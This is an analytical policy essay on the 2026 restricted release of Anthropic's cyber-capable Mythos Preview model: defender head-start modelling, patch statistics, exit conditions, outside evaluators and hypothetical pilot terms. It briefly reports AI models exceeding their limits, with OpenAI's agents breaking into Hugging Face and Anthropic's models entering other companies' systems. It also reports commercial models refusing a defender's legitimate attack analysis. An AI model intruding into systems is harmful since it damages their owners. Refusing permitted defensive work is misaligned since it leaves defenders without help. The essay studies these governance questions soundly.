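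Evidence that briefings by independent research groups changed votes or drafts is even scarcer. Legislators seldom record why they altered a sentence in a bill, and those who attend a briefing on AI risk are probably already worried. A group with more requests for briefings than it could meet might test their effect by choosing at random which offices to brief, then comparing how often briefed and unbriefed offices sponsored bills or proposed amendments. Even a positive result would not show whether the legislators wanted to limit the capability or give agencies more money to buy it.

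### The demonstration, the release and the accidents

The Mythos demonstration best explains the Trump administration's change of course on AI in spring 2026. The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day, but a year later its officials were discussing safety reviews and naming Mythos as the reason. Lawyers writing for Mondaq call Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the catalyst for the June order. However, one of Axios' sources said the plan for Pentagon testing was being developed before Mythos appeared.

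Officials were also reacting to what the model could do, which they would have learned from an ordinary launch too. The events of June allow a rough comparison. During nine weeks of restricted release, the government held meetings and wrote a voluntary scheme, but it imposed export controls three days after a model of the same class went on general sale. This suggests that wide release alarms officials more than a limited demonstration does. Glasswing may even have delayed compulsory limits by making the situation look under control.

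The comparison is imperfect because Commerce had a specific report to act on and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Politico reported, according to Bove, that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because officials asked OpenAI for a limit two weeks later.

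Anthropic's choice of a restricted release seems to have influenced how the government responded more than whether it did. Trusted partners appear in the June order, Lutnick's list of approved organisations and the launch of GPT-5.6. Supporters of limited demonstrations see this as a success, because the government got a rival to accept a limit like the one Anthropic had set itself. Critics see it as an example of the precedent mechanism, with officials arguing about who should be on the list and how soon to give everyone access.

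Security incidents explain the accord better than Mythos Preview does. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems. In September, the companies promised to stop their models from hacking or entering systems unintentionally, which addresses those incidents much more directly than it addresses Mythos Preview. The incidents cannot explain anything the government did before July.

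None of these events made American officials want less of the technology. On the day Commerce lifted its controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models with nuclear weapons. At the signing of the accord, Trump described AI as a contest with China and said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins."

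## Does a restricted release give defenders a useful head start?

A defender head start is the period in which selected defenders have a capability and attackers have no adequate equivalent. It protects people only if defenders fix flaws before it ends. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws quickly, but people still had to confirm each one, then write and install a patch. Meanwhile, other developers were building models that attackers might use instead.

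### The odds of finishing first

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models this race, starting from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar one another way. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a foreign model, or train a copy on the model's answers. A volunteer who maintains a free software library usually can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than excluded defenders do, withholding the model delays those defenders more than the attackers.

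In Commey's illustrative figures, a sophisticated attacker takes 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and an excluded defender takes 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, the attacker would have a 61 per cent chance of having found one, compared with 50 per cent for the defender.

A developer can try to avoid this by giving selected defenders the model first. The head start succeeds if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey assumes that each side's chance of finishing in the next week, if it hasn't finished already, never changes. The probability of success is then:

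probability = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t))

Here m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and t is the time until public release, in years. The first part, m/(m + s), is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers without a public release. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

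Commey's illustrative values are m = 2.5, which means that deployment takes 146 days on average, and s = 0.95. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, so t is 63/365, or 0.173. These values give a probability of about 33 per cent. If OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 ended the head start after 16 days, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. If defenders are slower, with m = 0.5, a 63-day head start gives only about 8 per cent.

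| Average time to deploy protection | 16 days | 63 days | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days (m = 9.1) | 32% | 75% | 91% |
| 146 days (m = 2.5) | 10% | 33% | 72% |
| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 2% | 8% | 34% |

The top row uses an estimate from Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Red Hat's Linux business. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, he estimates that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. The row is optimistic because finding the flaw and writing the patch also take time.

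Commey chose the values to show how the model behaves, and nobody has measured them, so none of these percentages is an estimate of what happened in 2026. The formula also treats all defenders as one and assumes every repair works.

It is still useful for showing what matters in a short window. With m = 2.5 and 63 days, the probability would rise only from 33 to 35 per cent if attackers could not find a substitute. Halving the defenders' average deployment time would raise it to 54 per cent. In a two-month window, defenders are much more likely to run out of time than to lose to an attacker who has found another model.

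### When did the head start end?

The calculation depends on the end date, which people can reasonably disagree about. In Commey's model, public release means anyone can download the weights. Anthropic put Fable 5 on its own servers behind classifiers that block much cyber work, so a criminal who bought a subscription on 9 June did not get everything Glasswing's members had. Mosk notes that the public version of GPT-5.5 also restricted high-risk cyber uses. On this view, neither launch ended the head start. But safeguards can fail, and a customer can use the model for some of an attacker's work, such as searching code for flaws, without asking for anything that looks like an attack.

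A rival's launch is also hard to fit into the formula. Commey counts it among the attackers' routes to a substitute, so it should raise s instead of shortening t. The 16-day calculation shows what would follow if GPT-5.5 had been an adequate substitute for everyone from its first day.

AISI's tests suggest that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on some tasks. In the first results from a 32-step simulated attack, GPT-5.5 completed one fewer attempt out of ten than Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks, at 71.4 per cent to 68.6. The simulated networks had no active defenders, though, so the results may not carry over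 to a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

The gap was wider in tests of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos Preview was well ahead on the US government's test. Mosk also cites an academic test built from 898 real vulnerabilities, in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. An attacker who wanted help getting through a network would have lost little by using GPT-5.5, if its safeguards had allowed this, but one who needed a new exploit would have been worse off.

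Models with downloadable weights are a more lasting threat to a head start, because no developer can block their users. According to Commey, AISI found in July 2026 that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the newer figure applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026.

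That may be too soon for the most dangerous skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, published on 23 July, apparently of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The model failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights four days later and recommended running them on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small criminal groups own. But cheaper models exist. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are public.

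An attacker might also gain access to the restricted model itself. Commey's attack rate allows for theft, but the formula leaves out leaks from the defenders chosen to receive the model, and Mosk assumes that attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. Both analyses would be too optimistic if an outsider had used an approved organisation's account. This risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during the restricted period, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and about 87 per cent with 200. Anthropic could close a hijacked account once it noticed, so an intrusion would do less lasting damage than the theft of the model's weights.

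The developer therefore has to choose between reaching more defenders and keeping the model away from attackers. If one attacker got in, defenders would still have a head start on the others. But a foreign intelligence service that got in would be the kind of attacker the restriction was meant to delay.

### How much did defenders fix?

The large companies in Project Glasswing seem to have used their time well. Mosk found that their disclosures of flaws more than doubled, and also checked whether repairs slowed as a result. One test used the report and repair dates of flaws that an outside programme had reported to software vendors. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing vendors took no longer than before to make repairs, and the figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors, whose security teams did not have the model, still passed on half of the repairs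 within a day.

The companies' own teams did much of the new work. The average Glasswing firm had been publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff, and that rose to 32. According to Techzine, a trade publication, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Anthropic model had found in an earlier version.

These results leave out flaws, possibly many, that companies had found but not yet disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all the Glasswing firms he studied. Firms may have kept up with the repairs that outsiders could see while a backlog of undisclosed flaws grew.

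The queue is partly visible for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans such software and keeps a dashboard that tracks what happens to the findings (Anthropic, 2026). Alan Coopersmith, a software engineer, copied the May figures into a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

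| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The counts include work by other Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone. Many of the reports in the November column were recent, and maintainers may still have been working on them. Even so, seven months after the announcement, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as "patched" once a fix has been added to the project's own code, but users aren't protected until they install that fix.

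The main delay came before maintainers heard about a flaw. Security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 94 per cent as real. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and had agreed with that rating for only 62 per cent.

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, called the results "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until a set period for repairs has passed, and VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerability records that credited Anthropic. But VulnCheck was right about duplicates, as Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November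 after finding that many flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

VulnCheck also noted that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But a successful head start would also keep the number low, because defenders would repair flaws before attackers used them. The number is too small to show which explanation is right. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1 per cent of all published flaws within three months, which would be 4 or 5 out of 442.

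Mosk looked directly for an effect on attacks. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The exploited share fell only because the firms disclosed many more flaws. The extra publicity therefore doesn't seem to have helped attackers, but the extra repairs haven't visibly reduced attacks either. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Attackers had also probably prepared many of the mid-2026 attacks before April.

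A patch may also fail to fix the vulnerability. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on attack and repair in five software environments, kept private so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. After a repair had stopped the first exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 further checks. Some of the 629 patches may have the same weakness, which would make the head start smaller than the count suggests.

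### Who was left out?

By November Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations to Glasswing by June. Most of the projects therefore had to repair flaws reported by a model they could not use. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since attackers would read the details too. Its public ledger contains a digital fingerprint for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the record. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the ledger also shows severity ratings from its model and from any outside firm that reviewed the flaw. But by November the ledger had only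 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 possible flaws, and it names the affected project only after the period for repairs has ended.

Maintainers were struggling with the number of reports from all sources. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* quotes Linux founder Linus Torvalds as saying in May that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. So many reports could lower m in Commey's formula for volunteers, even while raising the number of flaws they knew about.

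Anthropic has responded by sharing more of what the model finds. In August it opened Mythos 5's scans to business customers. It also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October it launched a scanner that checks open-source maintainers' code on request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers judge the findings themselves because Anthropic did not have enough people to do it.

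That gives small projects more access but also more work. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The 94 per cent that security firms confirmed covers only findings the firms had reviewed, so the curl results don't contradict it. They suggest that the firms' review was very useful to maintainers who now have to do without it.

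Governments and companies have also offered to help with repairs. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check AI-assisted findings and pass them to the right defenders, but the announcement included no figures on how much faster repairs had become. IBM and Red Hat promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for a project to find flaws and distribute tested patches.

Access to a general model did not always help defenders in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. Commey says the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model run on their own machines. Safeguards meant to prolong defenders' head start over attackers had instead hindered a defender, although one case doesn't show how often this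 happens.

The complaint about other countries is partly that they got access later, since all twelve launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic responded in June by expanding the programme to more than 15 countries, but it did not name the new members, so outsiders can't tell how well the expansion covered poorer countries. Chinese and Russian companies were excluded throughout. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control set by a private firm, and warns that a country's software security may come to depend on its access to other countries' models.

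Excluded countries still got some benefit. A hospital in Brazil that runs Windows receives the same patch as one in Ohio. Mosk found that after the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there than before, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They apparently moved to software where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview, though part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. These benefits do little for a country whose hospitals rely on local software that nobody has searched for flaws.

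### Would another policy protect more people?

Commey compares four policies by their total benefits and harms to society:

- keeping access controlled indefinitely
- giving selected defenders a head start and then publishing the weights with safeguards
- publishing the weights with safeguards at once
- publishing them with minimal restrictions

With the illustrative values, the defenders' head start is the best option, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. The best length is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allows.

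The ranking changes easily when the inputs change. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how quickly attackers find substitutes, how much casual misuse a public release would cause, and how much good the release would do. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, a defenders' head start in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. When he narrowed or widened the ranges, the share for controlled access varied from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent.

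The amount of casual misuse had an especially large effect. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. It also did much worse when the general benefits of release were large. Knowing exactly how fast attackers could find a substitute would therefore not be enough for a government to choose a policy.

*The Oracle's Gambit*, the game-theoretic model that favours controlling the order of access, supports a head start more strongly. Giving defenders the AI model first was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of its simulations. This result isn't directly comparable with Commey's, because Commey ranks policies by what is best for society rather than for the developer. A developer that profits from restricted access but doesn't bear the harm from flaws that excluded defenders leave open may restrict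 a model for longer than is best for society. The simulations also rely on estimates from language models, which are a weak substitute for records of real attacks and repairs.

Neither model directly compares Glasswing with the most plausible alternative, which was for Anthropic to wait and launch a hosted model with safeguards for everyone. Commey's alternatives to controlled access all involve publishing the weights, a much less reversible step. His paper lists six quantities that somebody would have to measure before using the model for a real decision, including the time between a defender's getting access and having a tested repair in use. Mosk's data cover part of that time for large vendors, and Anthropic's dashboard covers part of it for open-source projects, but both stop before the user installs the patch.

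## Which terms make a limited demonstration more likely to support restraint?

When a pilot starts, nobody knows how quickly its users will install repairs or how soon attackers will find a substitute. But the developer can set exit conditions in advance, which are findings or dates that would stop the pilot or bar its expansion.

### Writing an exit condition

In *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison working paper, Nemet (2026) reports that proposed early deployments of solar geoengineering would release about ten million times as much material as the largest proposed experiments. He sees value in working out which tests of intermediate size would teach scientists something, but warns that testing might make deployment more likely regardless of what scientists learn. He therefore wants testing programmes to specify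 beforehand when they should not proceed, for example if scientists identify an unacceptable risk.

A usable exit condition specifies what will be measured, which result triggers it, by what date, what happens then, and who decides. Few real ones specify all five. ARIA, the British agency that funds outdoor cooling experiments, has said that none will take place in the UK before late 2027, and that each will first need an independent environmental and legal assessment that the public can read. Anyone can check whether the assessment exists, but ARIA's statement doesn't specify what finding would stop an experiment. Amodei (2026) is vaguer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes that companies can build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop.

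Even a precise condition can fail if the measurement is inconclusive or comes too late. Anthropic (2026) described both problems in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

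A condition can also fail because the person who applies it wants the pilot to continue. Funders and local authorities could stop virology and geoengineering experiments because the researchers needed their money or permission. Outsiders usually can't stop a private developer's pilot unless the developer gives them that power by contract.

Nemet describes a trade-off between making a programme's conditions flexible enough to respond to surprises and making them robust against pressure to evade them. A developer could partly avoid this trade-off with a rule that lets it tighten its conditions at once but loosen them only after public notice. Solar geoengineering offers little evidence on any of this, since SRM360 counts only nine outdoor activities, some of which never went ahead.

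### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set exit conditions for the company itself. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

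Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge on 24 February. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to adopt some safeguards whatever its competitors do. It separately recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected, and thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later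 safeguards might be impossible without government help. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining those safeguards loosely enough to satisfy easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

These are serious reasons, but competitors were always likely to press ahead, so the pledge was likely to become hard to keep just when it mattered. Suppose that keeping a promise would do a developer 70 units of harm, in arbitrary units, and that openly breaking it would do 90 through lost trust. The developer keeps the promise. If it can instead revise the promise and publish its reasons, with only 30 units of harm from lost trust, it will revise. An observer who knows this should therefore expect the developer to hold back only when doing so would do it less than 30 units of harm.

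Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had already dropped a 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had made the original policy outdated.

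Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends revising such commitments because mature rules could take decades to develop. He compares the commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. According to Mowshowitz's critical newsletter article, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky later advocated the February changes. He makes a good argument for learning quickly, but a commitment that a company expects to rewrite cannot also assure outsiders that it will hold.

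The old policy did change behaviour. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks. Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so it was still willing to hold back without one.

### An expiry date

A developer can set a date on which every user's access ends unless somebody renews it. Those who want the pilot to continue then have to make a case for it, which makes it harder to keep the pilot going out of habit. Without an end date, someone has to decide to stop the pilot and face complaints from its users.

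A time limit is hardest on defenders, who may lose the tool halfway through a repair and will hesitate to reorganise their work around it. The main objection is that renewal can become a formality. This happened with American permission for reprocessing in Japan, which began with a two-year limit at Tokai and later covered whole programmes. Limiting the number of renewals would help.

### Outside evaluators who can publish

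If outsiders can inspect a pilot and publish what they find, the developer is not the only judge of whether it has met its own conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

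Evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it tests models for deception, but OpenAI's agents did carry out the attack during an internal test.

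Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo, METR and two other groups. The table compares the Anthropic arrangement, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

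| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
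| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Head Topics' repost of an NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, quotes a safety researcher complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. In December, Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had given evaluators the full access it promised.

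For the developer, evaluation risks leaking trade secrets and takes up staff time. Evaluators may also lack the capacity to do the job. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

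The main objection is that being able to publish findings does not give evaluators the power to stop a developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the safety officer normally have the final say on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's first assessments are also limited to how its models behave in training and internal use. They do not cover who should receive its restricted cyber models, so they cannot yet show whether access to those models is widening for good reasons.

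### A limit on revenue

A developer could charge pilot users only what it costs to run the model, or give any surplus to people who repair open-source software. It would then make no profit from the pilot, so withholding the model would be a more convincing costly signal, and sales staff would have less reason to press for expansion.

A revenue limit costs the developer money, and if it is too strict, even a sincere developer may decide against a pilot. The main objection to the limit is that the developer can still profit from the pilot in other ways. Publicity may help sell its other models, and a free trial can recruit paying customers, as Clearview's did among the police. A revenue limit therefore needs to include a ban, during the pilot, on signing users up for later paid access.

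### Expansion that depends on results

Anthropic released Claude in 2023 once public models had nearly caught up with it. A developer can rule out competitors' progress as a reason for wider release by committing in advance to widen access only when measurements from the pilot reach a published threshold. The measurements have to include users like those who would get access next, because pilots tend to select the most capable participants.

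This term may leave defenders without a tool even after criminals can buy an equivalent elsewhere. Critics would object that the restriction no longer protects anyone by then. A reasonable compromise is to let a rival's release trigger new tests, but not expansion. Under a related rule in Version 3.0, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. That makes it harder to use competition as an excuse, though the decision stays within Anthropic's own governance.

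### Commitments from competitors

If competitors accept the same limits, a careful developer loses fewer customers by holding back. An appendix to version 3.0 contains two promises by Anthropic that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own models until it at least matches their precautions. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make that argument itself or no longer believes it has a significant lead. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, so excellence at hacking alone would not qualify a model.

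Such promises reduce the developer's freedom to act alone, and negotiating them takes time. Amodei also warns that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. The main objection is that the least careful participant can undo the arrangement. If each of five developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a limit, there is only a 59 per cent chance that all five will. Each also has to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack that information. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks embedded evaluators would help because they could verify whether a company was following the practices it claimed to.

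### How much evidence is there?

| Term | Closest evidence | What rests on reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exit conditions | OpenAI published conditions for GPT-2, but nothing triggered them | That a developer would obey a condition that cost it a lot |
| Expiry date | Stockholm switched off its congestion charge when the trial ended | That a developer would let a popular pilot lapse |
| Outside evaluators | Independent observers exposed faults in London's face recognition trials, but the police expanded anyway | That publication would change a release decision |
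| Revenue limit | None | The whole case |
| Expansion tied to results | English and Chinese pilots show how sponsors expand for other reasons | That a written rule would prevent this |
| Competitors' commitments | Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators, but OpenAI's terms were narrower | That rivals would keep to an expensive limit |

The evidence shows what goes wrong without these terms more clearly than it shows that the terms would work. Outside evaluators have the strongest support of the six, because they have at least found problems that the organisation running a trial had missed or played down.

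### A worked set of terms

Suppose a developer has built a model, here called Locksmith, that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 1 February 2027 the developer publishes the terms of a pilot that will start on 1 March with 60 organisations. It chooses 40 and draws the other 20 by lot from hospitals, utilities and open-source projects that apply.

The terms name one person, a retired bank supervisor, as trustee. She decides on renewal and expansion, and the developer cannot dismiss her before the pilot ends. Two outside teams report publicly by 31 July, after the developer has had 14 days to ask for redactions that would keep unfixed flaws secret. The trustee settles any dispute over redactions and announces her decision on renewal and expansion by 15 August. All access lapses on 31 August unless she renews it, which she can do once, for six months.

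| What the outside teams check | Needed for expansion | Ends the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws confirmed by 1 June whose repairs users install within 60 days | At least 50% overall and 35% in the group chosen by lot | Under 20% overall |
| Whether hired attackers can get round the access controls in 500 hours | No success | A weakness the developer can't fix in 30 days |
| Attacks made through pilot accounts | None | An attack the developer fails to notice within 72 hours |

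If the results fall between the two columns, the trustee may renew access for existing users but may not add new ones. The developer may charge only its computing costs and may not sign pilot users up for later paid access. A rival's release triggers only a repeat of the 500-hour test. If two named rivals publish equivalent terms by 1 June, the developer will apply its own terms to its next cyber model too. The developer may tighten the terms at any time, but may loosen them only for a new pilot, after 60 days' notice.

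The developer could still ignore the trustee, so it puts $250 million in escrow, which goes to a fund for open-source repairs if she certifies a breach. It expects general sale to earn $20 million a month, or $240 million over the longest possible pilot, so it would lose more than it gained by breaking the terms. For a model that sold as well as Fable 5, at roughly $1.2 billion a quarter, the same sum would equal less than three weeks' sales and would do very little to deter a breach.

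In the good case, users confirm 2,000 serious flaws by 1 June and install repairs for 1,240 of them (62 per cent) in time. The group chosen by lot repairs 120 of its 300 (40 per cent). Nobody bypasses the controls or misuses an account. The trustee renews access until the end of February 2028 and lets the developer admit 180 more organisations. She does not approve general sale, because the pilot has tested only vetted users. Without the lottery, the developer would have reported a repair rate of 66 per cent and not known how hospitals would manage.

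In the bad case, a criminal takes over an approved firm's account on 10 June and uses Locksmith to break into one of the firm's suppliers. The developer notices nine days later. The outside teams confirm the dates, and the trustee has to end the pilot. Users can no longer direct the model themselves, but they can still have their code scanned for 30 days to finish repairs.

If a rival puts an equivalent model on general sale on 20 June, pilot users will complain that stopping protects nobody. They may be right, since attackers can buy the rival's model while 60 defenders lose Locksmith. The developer can propose a new pilot with better monitoring, but it must give 60 days' notice if it wants looser terms. A shorter notice period would help the defenders, but it would also make it easier for the developer to restart under weaker rules before outsiders had examined them.
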